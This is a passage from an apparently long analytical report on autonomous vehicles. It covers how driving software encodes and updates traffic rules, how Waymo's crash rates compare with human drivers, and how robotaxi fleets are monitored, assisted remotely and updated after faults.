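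Engineers write other rules as constraints on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Several times a second, the planner compares many possible paths, rejects those that break a strict rule (such as crossing a stop line on red) and adds a penalty to those that break a weaker one. To change such a rule, an engineer rewrites its condition or penalty, then retests the other rules because they compete. For example, a car may cross the centre line to pass a parked van, but not if a cyclist is coming the other way. In July 2026, Waymo gave "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as one cause of its vehicles entering freeway construction zones. That sounds like a fault in the ranking of rules, which editing the map would not fix.

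An ADS can also learn rules from recordings of human drivers. A network trained on enough junctions will learn roughly how long people wait at a stop sign and when they let others go first. No line of code contains these rules, so to change one, an engineer has to retrain the network on new examples or add a constraint that overrides it.

Many traffic rules involve the map, a programmed constraint and a learned model. At a red light, the map may hold the position of the signal and the stop line, a constraint may forbid crossing, and a learned model may predict whether a car coming from the left will stop. If the rule changes and the maker updates only one of these, the others may still reflect the old rule.

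### A new statute or highway code

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on its restricted roads, which are mostly streets with street lights, from 30 to 20 mph. A manufacturer that stored a speed limit for every street would have had to update thousands of entries, leaving out the roads that councils had exempted. If its software instead inferred the limit from street lights and the absence of a sign, an engineer could have changed a single value. But the software would then have needed to know whether the vehicle was in Wales or England, because the default in England was still 30 mph.

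The revision of the Highway Code is harder to put into software because it requires a judgement about what pedestrians intend to do. An ADS can detect whether a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, but to tell whether she is waiting to cross, it has to distinguish her from someone waiting for a friend or looking at a phone. If it gives way to everyone near a corner, it will hold up traffic and may surprise the driver behind. The rule also uses "should" rather than "must", so breaking it is not an offence in itself, although a court can take the breach into account. The maker therefore has to decide how strictly its vehicles will follow the rule.

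Old recordings make the repair harder still. Suppose a maker has 10,000 recordings of turns past a waiting pedestrian, and drivers gave way in 5% of them. It adds 1,000 recordings made after the change, in which drivers gave way 60% of the time. In the combined data, drivers give way in only 10% of the turns, so a network that imitates them will mostly follow the old rule. The maker could discard the old recordings, but it would lose the other information they contain about those junctions. A network trained to imitate the drivers in the new recordings alone would still break the rule 40% of the time.

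### A temporary order

Roadworks, parades and burst water mains temporarily suspend a street's usual rules. A city may announce a closure weeks ahead, but the workers who put out the cones decide exactly where it starts and when it ends.

Waymo issued a construction zone recall in July 2026 after its vehicles had driven past ramp-closure signs, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. The remedy combined new software, operational changes for "pre-planned construction zones" and more use of remote assistance. Advance planning can keep vehicles away from announced closures, but at any other closure the vehicle has to recognise the cones and signs, or stop and request remote assistance. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between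 1 October and 9 November 2026, which suggest that recognition was still the weak point.

### A command from a person with authority

Police officers directing traffic can overrule the signs and signals at a junction. In an information request to Waymo, NHTSA defines traffic control devices as signs, signals, markings, channelising devices and other devices that use colours, shapes, symbols, words or sounds. A company can map most of these or train its software to recognise them on camera. An officer's raised hand has no fixed location and may apply to one car but not the next.

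In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over how they respond to officers' hand signals. A vehicle may stop for a signal but then fail to stay stopped, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's summary of the federal notice, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The defect affects software released before 17 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

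Waymo completed the update on 6 November, so the new software seems to have taken about seven weeks to reach every vehicle. The company then filed the recall on 19 November, according to the statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

A crash in Austin, Texas, in May 2026 looks similar. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, describes a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo vehicle stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove into the junction, where it collided with a car that an officer had meanwhile sent through from the side. The report gives the speed as 8 mph, and nobody was hurt. It doesn't mention an officer out of view, so this may or may not be the collision behind the recall. It does record that the vehicle was within its ODD, so Waymo had not excluded police-controlled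 junctions from the places its vehicles could drive.

Neither account explains what the software did wrong. One possibility is that it treated the command as something it had to see continuously. An engineer could write the rule in either of these ways:

- Stay stopped while an officer who is signalling "stop" is in view.
- Stay stopped from the moment an officer signals "stop" until someone with authority releases the vehicle.

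The two rules produce the same behaviour while the officer stays in view, so a test in which nothing passes in front of the officer won't show the difference. When a lorry drives between the officer and the vehicle, the first rule lets the vehicle go, while the second holds it until the officer waves it on. But if the officer gets back into the patrol car without waving, the second rule keeps the vehicle waiting indefinitely. It then needs a time limit, a remote assistant or some way of detecting that the traffic lights are working again and other drivers are obeying them.

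Hand signals are a known hazard, and Waymo's vehicles could evidently respond to them. The gap was in a detail of the scenario, similar to the San Francisco case in which the rear of an articulated bus hid the front. This supports the view that a maker can't easily show that its scenario set is detailed enough. As with the chains and gates, though, the public record doesn't include the number of such junctions that the fleet crosses safely.

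Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, raises further cases, such as a person who waves the vehicle through a red light but isn't a police officer. The ADS has to infer authority from a uniform, a vest or the way other drivers react. A prankster can send it through a red light if it obeys anyone in a reflective vest, but it may ignore a passer-by warning drivers about a crash around the bend if it obeys only a recognised police uniform. Hogan also describes the "traffic break", in which a California patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold drivers back. He was confused the first time he met one but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, whereas a Waymo vehicle in the same position tried to get past.

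### The same vehicle in a different place

When a company expands its service to a new city, its vehicles may have to follow different traffic rules even if no law changes. In most of California, a driver may turn right on a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. In New York City, drivers may do so only where a sign allows it. In August 2025, Waymo received a permit to test its vehicles there with a trained specialist behind the wheel. A vehicle that still followed the rule it had learned in San Francisco would make illegal turns at most of Manhattan's traffic lights.

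State rules on stopping for school buses can differ in small ways. On an undivided road with two lanes in each direction, California doesn't require oncoming drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Texas requires them to stop unless a barrier or other physical separation divides the road. When Waymo opened its service in Austin in March 2025, its software therefore had to apply a different rule there than in California. This difference doesn't seem to explain the fleet's later problems with school buses, because Waymo's recall report describes vehicles that had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on too early.

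These differences are in published laws, so a careful maker can list them before moving to a new area. Local customs are harder to list. In Pittsburgh, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. No statute requires this, and a visitor who doesn't know the custom may be surprised by a car turning across the road. An ADS can learn the custom from local recordings, but it must not apply it in cities where drivers don't follow it.

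Regulators control some moves into new areas. In January 2026, Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve a revised passenger safety plan for a larger ODD, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved on 21 November 2025. Such approvals let officials ask about local rules before the vehicles arrive, but a rule change in a city where the vehicles already drive doesn't trigger a new approval.

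### Rules written for automated vehicles

Legislatures have also begun to write rules that apply only to automated vehicles. California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in September 2024, has allowed police since 1 July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle they see break a traffic law. Before that, officers had no clear way to cite a vehicle without a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo vehicle after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go without a ticket. The notice doesn't carry a fine, but it goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

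A notice of this kind adds a consequence for breaking rules that the vehicle already had to follow, but other parts of the law require new behaviour. Emergency officials can send the manufacturer an electronic message that marks out an area, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The vehicle must also have a voice link that lets emergency crews speak to a remote operator.

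Tests done before the bill existed could not have checked whether a fleet obeyed such a message. A maker would have to test many vehicles together, because the message reaches them all at once. In the San Francisco power cut, before the rule took effect, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. In the invented staffing example used earlier, 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per vehicle could help 80 vehicles in two minutes. A fleet can comply quickly only if nearly all its vehicles can leave without help, by streets that are still open.

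However, manufacturers had 21 months between the bill's signing and the date it took effect to write software for the requirement and test it. New legislation is therefore weaker evidence of unknown unknowns, because a rule with a published start date is a known change. Such a rule does show that test results go out of date and that manufacturers have to repeat the tests against the new rule. A rule can also arrive with little warning and still be easy to follow. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company could comply by removing those roads from its vehicles' permitted routes.

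Britain has passed a wider law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but much of it is not yet in force. The government aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act sets the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. Such a driver follows the current Highway Code, so a vehicle approved under this standard would have to keep up with later revisions.

### Traffic orders that a computer can read

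If authorities published their rules as data, manufacturers could learn of changes without their vehicles having to encounter them on the road. In Britain, councils set many local rules, such as speed limits, one-way streets and weight limits, through legal documents called traffic regulation orders. Councils have traditionally announced these orders in local newspapers. A digital traffic regulation order contains the same rule in a standard format, with its location, dates and exemptions.

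The 2024 Act allows ministers to require authorities in England to supply this information. By 2025, the Department for Transport had a trial version of a central service that councils and their software suppliers could send orders to. ISO 24315, an international series of documents on the "management of electronic traffic regulations", describes how such systems should work, but it doesn't supply any city's rules. In the United States, many road agencies already publish roadworks data in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange.

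Such data would help most with the rules that makers already keep in their maps. The table compares the changes discussed above.

| Change | Warning before it applies | What a digital order could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph default in Wales | over a year | the limit on every street |
| Giving way to waiting pedestrians | public consultation in 2020 | the text, but not how to recognise someone waiting |
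| Planned roadworks | days or weeks | the dates and place, but not where the cones end up |
| Closure after a crash | none | the closure, once someone has entered it |
| Officer's hand signal | none | nothing useful |
| Local custom | no starting date | nothing |

Delay matters much more for short closures. If a six-week closure appears in the data a day late, the data are wrong for about 2% of its duration. If police close a road for 40 minutes after a crash and the entry appears after 15, the data are wrong for more than a third of the closure, and the first vehicles to arrive are the most likely to meet people standing in the road. A fleet can shorten the delay by having the first vehicle that meets the closure warn the others, but that vehicle still has to recognise the closure without help. California's emergency message is the closest thing to a digital order for sudden events, but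 it covers an area and can't be used to make one vehicle wait while another goes.

Digital orders also create a new kind of error, in which the data don't match the street. A council may publish a new limit before its workers have changed the signs, or workers may leave a road closed after the order has expired. Human drivers follow the signs, and British courts generally can't convict someone of speeding where the legally required signs are missing. An ADS could take the lower of two conflicting speed limits, which is usually safe, but it has no such easy choice when the data show a street as one-way northbound and the sign at the corner points south.

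## What the crash rates of deployed fleets show

Although Waymo's vehicles have hit chains, driven into floodwater and misread police officers, they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would probably have had over the same distance in the same places.

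| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

(The crash counts are worked out from the reductions that Waymo publishes.)

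The comparison between Waymo's crash rates and those of human drivers is the best evidence so far that a vehicle can be safe even if its makers tested it against an incomplete set of scenarios. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the human crash rates, which Waymo has to estimate.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies, and human crashes from police records. Companies have had to report even scratches, while drivers often report nothing unless somebody is hurt or the damage is substantial. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sources record fairly well.

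It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both vehicles' miles are in the human total. The average US crash in 2022 involved about 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would give little more than half the correct human rate.

The human figures include only passenger vehicles on non-freeway streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. The human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so the overall reduction of 82% depends heavily on that city. In Los Angeles the reduction is 65%.

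NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. The reduction would be 74% instead of 82% without this correction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way.

Another problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82%, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

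The 82% compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles they drive. The figure therefore measures how much safer the streets are than if average drivers had made the same trips, not how Waymo compares with a good driver.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a 2025 analysis of 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in that analysis was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes.

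### Checks by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where the automation was not engaged, which left 736 crashes from all companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of these to the police, including 64 that involved a Waymo vehicle with no human driver.

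Waymo's vehicles had covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing for chance in the 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 76%. The true reduction could be larger, because many drivers don't report crashes that a reasonable person would. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

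The two sources disagree much more about individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, one of its best results for any city, but IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, although this figure is based on few crashes. The studies cover different years and types of crash, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place. If San Francisco's drivers report unusually few minor crashes, the IIHS study would underestimate the human crash rate there, and therefore Waymo's reduction. Neither study shows whether this is the case, so the overall reduction is better established than the ranking of cities.

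Crash rates can also be checked against insurance claims, which don't rely on police reports. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Because there were only two injury claims, the interval around the 92% is wide, from about 71% to 99%. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

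### Other companies' fleets

IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies, but couldn't calculate their crash rates because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise once had a human benchmark for its fleet, based on 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving, but other researchers would still need the fleet's mileage to check a comparison with it.

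*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, because the mileage needed to calculate rates is missing. The mix can show what kinds of crash a fleet tends to have, but not whether the fleet is safe. For example, front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected 17% for human drivers. Waymo's vehicles still have about half as many of these crashes per mile as human drivers, and the share is high because the reduction in other types of crash is even larger.

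The evidence for a safe driverless fleet comes almost entirely from one company. It shows that such a fleet is possible, but a passenger in another company's robotaxi can't assume a similar crash rate.

### Too few miles to measure deaths

The reduction in serious crashes is based on only three events. If crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over that distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. That is 85% to 99% fewer than the 58 expected from human drivers, a large reduction even at the low end.

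Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. It counts them in the serious category, so there were at most three, unless a police report was still missing when the company compiled the data. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
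|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 3.2 |

The national death rate used earlier, 1.09 per 100 million miles, falls within all of these intervals. With two fatal crashes, the fleet would need about 660 million miles before the whole interval fell below 1.09. The mileage formula requires slightly less driving because it tests only whether the rate is too high. The national rate is also a poor match because it counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides human rates for the 50 largest US urban areas, which can be used for comparison once the fleet has driven enough miles.

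Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the vehicles would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But the simulations started from human crashes, so they can't reveal deaths that only an automated vehicle would cause, such as those from an unknown unknown.

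### One average for many versions and cities

The 271.3 million miles include every software version that has operated without a human driver since the service began. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to this in an interview for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). He argues that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the system that drove many of those miles may differ from the one on the road today.

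Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety feature, as in studies of automatic emergency braking that combine several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether a technology has helped so far, but not for judging the latest version.

A partial test is possible because Waymo published the same kind of figures through December 2025. Subtracting them from the June totals gives the record for the first half of 2026. The table covers the four cities in both sets of figures and omits Atlanta, which Waymo added later.

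| | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 82% |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Reduction in airbag crashes | 83% | 78% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |

Injury crashes became slightly less frequent and airbag crashes slightly more frequent, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. (The subtraction is valid only if Waymo didn't revise its earlier counts or method.) The recent fleet therefore seems about as safe as the older one, which answers much of Reimer's objection for common types of crash.

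The objection is much stronger for rare crashes. Suppose a faulty update made the vehicles as dangerous as human drivers for 10 million miles. Injury crashes would rise from about 7 to 38 over that distance, which Waymo could hardly miss. But only about two serious crashes would be expected, with a 12% chance of none. The overall reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to about 91%. Outsiders couldn't trace the change to the update, because Waymo publishes its mileage by place but not by software version.

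Pooling cities causes a similar problem when a company moves into a new city. Jang wanted to help insurers set prices for such a move, using 648 Waymo crashes of any severity from June 2025 to April 2026. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin together had 7.4 crashes per million miles. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, but it had 134. Part of this gap arises because Jang divided the recent miles among the cities according to their shares of all miles since service began. Phoenix had 40% of the older miles but only about a quarter of those driven in early 2026, so this method overstates its recent miles and makes its crash rate look too low.

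For a hypothetical service in Miami, Jang's model gives a 95% interval of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, which is far too wide to plan with. The model's central estimates for three new cities are all around one crash per million miles. These are probably too low, because they are well below the rate in any of the four existing cities. Even with data from 116 million miles in those four cities, matched to a new city by its roads and population, the model's estimate of the new city's crash rate was very uncertain.

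### Freeways and other gaps in the average

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its safety comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because its vehicles have driven too few miles on them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since provided separate freeway crash rates for human drivers.

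It is right to compare crash rates on freeways separately from those on other roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, an older study of driver assistance, examined a claim that cars with more automation had a 43% lower crash rate. The difference shrank to 10% after the study adjusted for the share of driving done on freeways.

Combining street and freeway data would also hide a problem on freeways. Suppose 2% of a fleet's miles were on freeways, where it had three injury crashes per million miles, more than four times its rate on city streets. Its overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72, and its advantage over the human street rate would fall by only one percentage point. A company could report this average accurately while its freeway service was dangerous. Waymo's street record therefore could not resolve the state's concerns when California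 barred the company from freeways in November 2026.

An injury rate also misses failures that happen not to hurt anyone, such as Waymo's collisions with gates and chains or the loss of the empty vehicle in the San Antonio flood. Waymo counts a crash only if its vehicle hits something or is hit, so the comparison excludes some harm that an automated fleet could cause, such as a collision between two other cars swerving around a stopped robotaxi or an ambulance delay like the one in the San Francisco power cut. The rule is reasonable because police records leave out vehicles that nothing touched.

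### A demonstration that came after release

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that a vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's record covers almost exactly that distance, and at the company's current pace of millions of miles a week, its vehicles must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. This distance was too long to drive before release, and the vehicles covered it afterwards, without a safety driver, mostly as a public taxi service, and over several years of software updates.

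A defender of testing before release could argue that the results prove the testing worked. Waymo makes a version of this argument when it describes its crash record as a post-deployment check on its process for approving each release. Its injury crash rate is well below the human rate in all five cities, including Atlanta, where the service is newest. The cities aren't fully independent trials, because Waymo uses the same software in all of them. If they were, Littlewood and Strigini's rule for repeated successes would give a sixth city a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of the same result.

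Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, not with a rate it forecast before release, so the comparison doesn't show whether the company could have known then how safe its vehicles would be.

### The case for releasing before everything is known

If automated vehicles can be safer than human drivers before testing is complete, waiting for it to finish leads to avoidable deaths, as Kalra and Groves argued in a 2017 RAND study. According to Waymo's summary, they compared releasing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that releasing earlier prevented more harm.

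Suppose a company's fleet could replace human drivers who would otherwise kill 100 people a year. If the company releases the fleet now, it prevents 10 deaths in the first year and, as it improves, 10 more each year than the year before. By the end of the ninth year, when it prevents 90 deaths, it has saved 450 lives in total. Waiting until the ninth year to release a vehicle that prevents 90 deaths a year saves only 90 lives over the same period.

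The result depends on the early vehicle improving after release. If it never got better, it would also save 90 lives in nine years, and from then on waiting would save 80 more lives every year. But if the software can learn what it needs only by driving on public roads, waiting may never produce the better vehicle. Waymo's record so far doesn't show steady improvement relative to human drivers, since the reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million. Holding that level while moving into new cities may be an achievement, but the example assumes that the vehicle keeps improving.

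The company also has to know before release that its vehicle is slightly safer, which is very hard. Measuring a death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles, four times as many as Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring it to within 20%. A company that believed its vehicle was 10% safer could easily release one that was 10% more dangerous. Waymo's vehicles turned out to be safer by much more than 10% when measured by injuries, but that became clear only in service.

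An average crash rate can also hide a fault that all the vehicles share. Waymo's vehicles have had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A single software fault that caused 55 serious crashes across the fleet in one day would cancel that advantage. Nothing like this has happened, but the confidence intervals above assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for the possibility.

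People also disagree about how large the margin should be. The Governors Highway Safety Association, in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, criticises demanding flawless automated vehicles while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Reimer thinks companies should be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers before they expand. By Waymo's figures, its vehicles have about one-nineteenth as many serious crashes as human drivers and between one-sixth and one-fifth as many injury crashes. If "magnitudes" means at least a factor of ten, these figures meet his standard for serious crashes but not for injury crashes in general.

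Finally, the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit, and pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to be exposed to robotaxis. So far, pedestrians seem to have gained more than most, with 7 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 93. Injury crashes with cyclists fell by 86% and those with motorcyclists by 82%. The smallest reduction in any major group was 48%, for rear-end crashes. But seven pedestrian crashes are too few to show whether children, wheelchair users or road workers are as well protected as other pedestrians.

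## How vehicles are monitored and updated in service

While Waymo was building up its crash record over several years, it kept finding faults, restricting its service and replacing its software. Other companies follow a similar cycle. When a vehicle gets into difficulty, it stops or asks a person for help, and records what happened. Staff sort the recordings and engineers look for the cause. The company then changes the software or the operational design domain (ODD), tests the change and releases it. This cycle can make up for gaps in the scenario set, but only if the vehicle or someone at the company notices the problems they cause.

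### Noticing trouble and coming to a stop

An ADS has to monitor itself as well as the road. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) calls this "self-perception", meaning that the vehicle measures how well its own parts are working and adjusts its driving accordingly. It gives the example of Zoox, whose "robot monitor" keeps an overall assessment of the health of the vehicle's hardware and software.

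Broken parts are easier to detect than perception errors. A dead lidar stops sending data, but a network that misses a pedestrian produces the same kind of output as it would for an empty road. Schubert and colleagues point out that a vehicle can't directly measure how often it misses pedestrians at a crossing. Engineers have to use indirect measures, such as disagreement between several networks, or conditions that make misses more likely, such as darkness, weather and speed.

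When the ADS detects that it can't continue, it should bring the vehicle to a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls a minimal risk condition. A Canadian proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as possible stopping places. Some of these are much safer than others, and a robotaxi that stops in its lane just past a bend may cause a crash. The UN working group has left such collisions for its next phase of work.

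### Asking a person for help

According to a British paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, "remote support" can mean disabling the ADS from a distance, monitoring the fleet, giving a vehicle information while it drives itself (remote assistance), or driving it from a distance (remote driving). Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may not drive the vehicle but may confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

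Koopman argues that robotaxis can't yet do without remote assistance except within very narrow limits, and that its safety depends on four conditions:

1. The vehicle knows when to ask for help.
2. The assistant understands the scene, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant has the time and the control needed to solve the problem.
4. The assistant seldom makes a dangerous mistake, because the vehicle can't be expected to catch it.

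The second condition is hard to meet. An assistant who sees a pedestrian on the ground needs to know whether the vehicle hit her or she tripped, and the live picture may not show this. Working it out can take tens of seconds while traffic keeps moving. On the fourth condition, a vehicle that requests help because it can't identify the colour of a traffic light can't detect a wrong answer.

The public evidence suggests that the first condition is the weakest. In five of the seven incidents examined earlier (the bus, the towed pickup, the dragged pedestrian, the barriers and the floodwater), the published accounts describe vehicles that carried on without waiting for a person's answer. Koopman calls detecting when help is needed "a huge technical challenge", because machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in situations it wasn't trained for. The third condition failed in the San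 Francisco power cut, when the vehicles requested help but the assistants could not answer in time.

This ranking may partly reflect which failures become public. A vehicle that fails to request help may crash, but a request that gets a good answer leaves no public record, and companies publish little about how often their remote assistants are wrong. A company could measure the first condition better by having reviewers watch a random sample of ordinary trips and count the times the vehicle should have requested help.

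Meeting the first condition also costs money. Suppose each vehicle requests help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. An assistant who was never idle could serve 240 vehicles. If engineers set the vehicles to request help five times as often, the same assistant could serve only 48. A company therefore has a financial reason to make its vehicles request help less often, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that it had done so.

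China's transport ministry has limited that choice with a 2023 guide for automated transport services, which calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, the 829 vehicles in the San Francisco power cut would have had 277 assistants. That would have been enough to answer all 276 simultaneous requests in the earlier invented example, but nearly all the assistants would have been idle on a normal day.

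### From a recording to a change

A fleet produces far more sensor data than people can watch, so software has to select the moments worth reviewing, such as collisions, hard braking and requests for assistance. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's vehicles drove about 3.5 million miles a week. If a fleet driving that distance braked hard once every 1,000 miles, it would generate 3,500 recordings a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 15 people working full time.

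Staff sort events by how much harm they could have done and how likely they are to recur. The actual outcome is a poor guide because the same fault could wash an empty car or an occupied one into a creek. Koopman wants companies to fix an edge case the first time they see it, instead of waiting for one that makes the news.

These triggers miss some detection failures. A vehicle that passes 20 centimetres from a child it never detected doesn't brake, hit anything or ask for help, so no trigger saves the recording. Engineers can find some of these cases by running a larger, slower perception model over a sample of ordinary recordings and comparing its detections with those the vehicle made on the road, but this won't reveal a child that both models miss.

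To find the cause, engineers replay the recording through the software and look for the first step that went wrong. This is easier when separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning. In the Tempe crash, investigators could list every label the software gave the pedestrian and every path it predicted for her. An end-to-end system uses a single network and may produce no such list. Japan has warned the UN working group that such systems make it hard to reproduce a failure and trace its root cause, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

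The company can then narrow the ODD, change the software, or both. Narrowing the ODD is quicker because the vehicle doesn't need new capabilities. Waymo restricted its service on the day of the San Antonio flood, whereas its update for police hand signals seems to have taken weeks to reach every vehicle. But a restriction helps only if the company can predict where the dangerous conditions will be, which Waymo failed to do in Atlanta. Lifting a restriction is riskier than imposing one, because the company then relies on the software change.

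### Safety performance indicators

Individual recordings show particular faults, but to find out whether the vehicle is still as safe as its maker argued at release, the maker has to check the safety case itself. UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, provides safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator consists of a measured quantity and a threshold, and is attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports that claim, even if the vehicle's other figures are good. Schubert and colleagues describe these indicators as a way to check whether the assumptions behind a safety case hold.

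For example, a maker might claim that its ADS detects pedestrians at crossings early enough to stop without braking hard, and set the threshold at one late detection per 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. The maker can count late detections afterwards, because a recording that shows a pedestrian clearly at 15 metres also shows where she was when the vehicle should have detected her.

| Conditions | Encounters in a month | Late detections | Rate per 10,000 |
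|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and wet | 10,000 | 22 | 22 |
| All others | 190,000 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Total | 200,000 | 34 | 1.7 |

At the threshold rate, the maker would expect 20 late detections in a month. A vehicle at the threshold would have 34 or more in only about one month in 370, so the maker should treat the claim as false. If there were 23, the maker should keep watching, since a vehicle at the threshold would have 23 or more by chance in over a quarter of months. The breakdown shows that the rate is 22 times the threshold in dark, wet conditions and well below it elsewhere, so the maker can suspend service on rainy nights, keep the rest running and start work on a repair.

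A maker could also attach an indicator to the claim that few unknown hazards remain. It might state at release that its fleet will meet a hazard missing from its hazard list no more than once per million miles. After 20 million miles, 34 such encounters would refute this claim as firmly as 34 late detections refuted the other claim. The threshold would be a forecast made before release, which the crash comparisons in the previous section lack. The test would still depend on staff recognising unlisted hazards, and on a rule fixed beforehand for deciding whether an event matched the list.

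### How many miles each indicator needs

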